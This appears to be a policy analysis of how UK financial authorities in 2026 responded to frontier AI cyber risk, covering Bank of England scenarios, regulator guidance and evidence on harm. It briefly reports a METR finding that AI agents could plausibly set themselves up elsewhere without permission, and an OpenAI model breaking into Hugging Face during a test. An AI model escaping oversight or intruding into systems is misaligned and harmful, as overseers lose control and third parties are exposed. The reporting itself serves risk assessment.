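Frontier AI could make such years more likely. A model might find a flaw in software that many customers use, and an attacker can run many copies of a model against many companies at once. Past claims would then be a poor guide to future ones, because they come from a period when skilled attackers were scarce. Insurers can protect themselves by capping payouts, excluding some events or buying reinsurance, but caps and exclusions leave more of the loss with the customer.

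Insurance therefore moves the cost of an attack without preventing the disruption. If many banks followed the authorities' advice and bought more cover, insurers, which the PRA also supervises, would bear some of the banks' cyber losses. The July report's chapter on frontier AI contains no estimate of what insurers might have to pay.

Insurance Business' *Bank of England chief warns AI cyber risk threatens financial stability* describes the London cyber market as quietly worried that AI could turn an attack on one company into a danger for the whole financial system. This is a trade publication's account of the market's mood and does not show how large insurers' exposure is.

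### Later evidence: the Financial Policy Committee's scenarios

The FPC discussed frontier AI on 26 June, six weeks after the joint statement, and endorsed that statement. The Bank published the results of the discussion in early July. The committee thought the danger depended on how much further the models improve, how quickly attackers gain access to them, and how quickly firms adapt. It combined these factors into three scenarios, which it called indicative.

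| Scenario | Models and attackers | Firms and suppliers | Backlog of unfixed flaws | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | Attacking ability does not grow or spread rapidly | Adapt quickly | Broadly stable | Constant patching, and dependence on a few AI companies |
| Alternative | Models improve, but cannot reliably attack well-defended targets at scale | Large firms adapt and others lag behind | No rapid rise at firms | A failure at a shared supplier or in another critical sector |
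| Worst case | Attacking ability grows rapidly and attackers gain access quickly | Do not adapt quickly enough | Rises sharply | A cyber event across the whole system |

Firms have to patch much more in all three scenarios, including the best case, so the joint statement's advice is useful even if its claim about skilled practitioners is wrong. The scenarios are less helpful for deciding how much to spend, because the committee did not assign probabilities to them.

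The committee also showed how the Bank interpreted the technical evidence. The most striking figure for speed came from AISI's April evaluation of GPT-5.5. The model took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve a reverse-engineering challenge that took a human expert about 12 hours, making it roughly 70 times faster on that single task. Unlike most claims about speed, this figure compares a model and a person on the same problem. AISI published it two weeks before the joint statement.

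The July report also gives the basis for Bailey's remark to Parliament that leading models still struggle outside a test. The Bank of England inferred this from METR's Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May. METR examined whether AI agents inside AI companies could set themselves up somewhere without permission, and concluded that they plausibly could, but not robustly. The Bank acknowledged that METR had not directly tested attacks on other people's systems. The evidence for Bailey's main reassurance about the models' limits was therefore indirect, as was the evidence for the authorities' claim about skill in May.

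Smaller firms were a particular concern. They often have simpler systems because they buy more of their software, but they have fewer specialists and less money for constant patching. The committee saw a stronger case for shared defences that these firms could not build alone.

### Later evidence: from the G20 letter to the November practices

Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally. At the end of August he wrote in that role to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, the group of major economies. CIR Magazine's *Bailey warns G20 over AI cyber risk to markets* quotes him calling frontier AI "the most immediate concern from a financial stability perspective" and reports that he advised preparing for simultaneous disruption at several firms.

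According to Euronews (2026), Bailey repeated his July wording about the "speed, scale and economics" of cyber risk, again without claiming that models exceed a skilled practitioner. He singled out highly concentrated third-party suppliers as the reason an attack could damage confidence across the system. He also called for international steps to support the safe release of models. *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes him explaining that the risks "will not respect national borders".

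In September the FCA published observations from its discussions with firms, again without new rules. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reported that firms were getting better at finding and analysing flaws as the models advanced, but that the models needed suitable controls and processes around them. A month later, *FCA warns AI may reveal more cyber vulnerabilities firms can cope with* (Hodge, 2026) reported the regulator's concern that firms' existing controls could not keep up.

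The most detailed advice came on 19 November, when the PRA, the FCA and the Bank published non-binding practices on AI and cyber risk. Financial News reports that the authorities want firms to replace periodic searches for flaws with continuous monitoring, starting with the systems that face the outside world and working inwards. They want firms to look for bad settings and other security gaps as well as software flaws.

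The regulators also encouraged "hot patching", in which a firm installs fixes automatically without interrupting the service, although a faulty fix can still break the system. They cautioned that an AI model can give different answers when it assesses the same system twice, so people need to check its findings.

The regulators wrote that AI reduces the cost, skills and time attackers need, and that attackers can exploit flaws within hours or days instead of weeks or months. Like the NCSC's autumn forecast, this is a claim about people who use AI, so it is easier to defend than the authorities' sentence in May. It still gives banks reason to prepare for more attackers.

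A week later, the FPC wrote in the Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that AI was making cyber and operational risks "a more prominent threat to financial stability". It noted continued progress, especially in AI agents and open-weight models. Both developments point towards the worst of its July scenarios, in which models improve quickly and attackers soon gain access. In that scenario firms also adapt too slowly, but there is much less public evidence on how quickly they are adapting.

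Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank's 2027 cyber stress test will include a frontier AI scenario. The authorities also planned a December 2026 exercise to practise coordinating during several AI-related incidents at once. In October, CMORG rehearsed the failure of a global cloud provider, which is close to the FPC's second scenario. Since July, firms with access to advanced models have shared what they learn with the authorities in a new forum.

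### Objections and replies

Some critics thought the regulators had reacted too late. At the July hearing, the MP Bobby Dean recalled that they had treated AI as one more risk to manage and considered their existing rules sufficient for any technology. He asked what they had failed to foresee and whether they still held that view.

Bailey replied that the developers had been surprised too, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He did not say directly whether the existing rules were still enough. The authorities had relied on the existing framework in May, but in its July report the Bank asked whether current expectations, tools and coordination would remain sufficient if AI left less time to contain an attack.

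Bailey explained the surprise less convincingly, telling MPs that the models had advanced so fast because they were "self-learning" in a recursive process. His own institution had written a week earlier that fully autonomous self-improvement of this kind was unproven, and Anthropic had attributed Mythos Preview's abilities to general progress in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

The policy analyst Connor Axiotes thought the danger was far greater than the authorities acknowledged. After OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, he argued in the Daily Mail that the Bank's security was less sophisticated than Hugging Face's. Investment International quotes his claim that "all high street banks and pharmacists could be easily infiltrated" by a rogue or malicious model.

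Bailey (2026), in *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail*, agreed that the threat was serious but called the claim about the Bank "totally wrong, unfounded and dangerous". He would not describe the Bank's defences, for security reasons, so readers could not check his denial. Better evidence against Axiotes came in December, when AISI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on its hardened network. But newer OpenAI models succeeded, so this evidence may already be out of date.

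UK Finance, the banks' trade association, stressed the limits of the tests in its summary of the July report, repeating the FPC's caution about well-defended targets and emphasis on basic security controls. Bailey similarly told MPs that an attacker could not simply take Mythos home and plug it in.

It is also unclear whether advice is enough. The authorities created no new requirements in May, September or November. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, defended this in November, saying that "our response shouldn't always be more rules" and that firms had asked for clarity about what good cyber resilience looks like. Non-binding advice is quicker to issue than rules, which matters because Bailey had told MPs that more powerful models replace the leading ones every two or three months. The consultation that accompanied the November practices, on how existing rules apply to cyber risk,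 closes on 26 February 2027. By then more than nine months will have passed since the joint statement, and at the pace Bailey described, developers will have replaced their leading models at least three times.

### Whether the harm has appeared

Firms already face the extra work. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 64% of respondents said that vulnerability management and patching had gained the most management attention as a result of frontier AI. Respondents also looked ahead, and 88% expected the models' cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their firm's risks over the next two years. The second figure is a forecast by firms that regulators had been warning for months, so it adds little independent evidence of danger.

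Cyber incident reports have also risen. In October 2026, the FCA received its second-highest monthly total in five years, 52% above an earlier peak in May 2025. Financial News does not report that the regulators attributed the rise to AI. The total would also include incidents with other causes, and firms recently told to watch their systems more closely may notice and report more incidents.

The number of attacks was already growing before these models existed. Liz Oakes, a member of the FPC, said in a speech that the NCSC had counted more than 200 nationally significant cyber incidents in 2025, up from 89 in 2024. A further rise in 2026 could therefore be a continuation of that trend. In a Bank survey from early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, 82% of respondents from the financial system already named a cyber attack among the five biggest risks to the system.

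The FPC's July chapter on frontier AI describes no attack in which a criminal used one of these models against a British bank or insurer. The summary of the committee's November report cites "recent incidents" as examples of how hard AI agents are to control, but does not mention criminals using such agents against banks.
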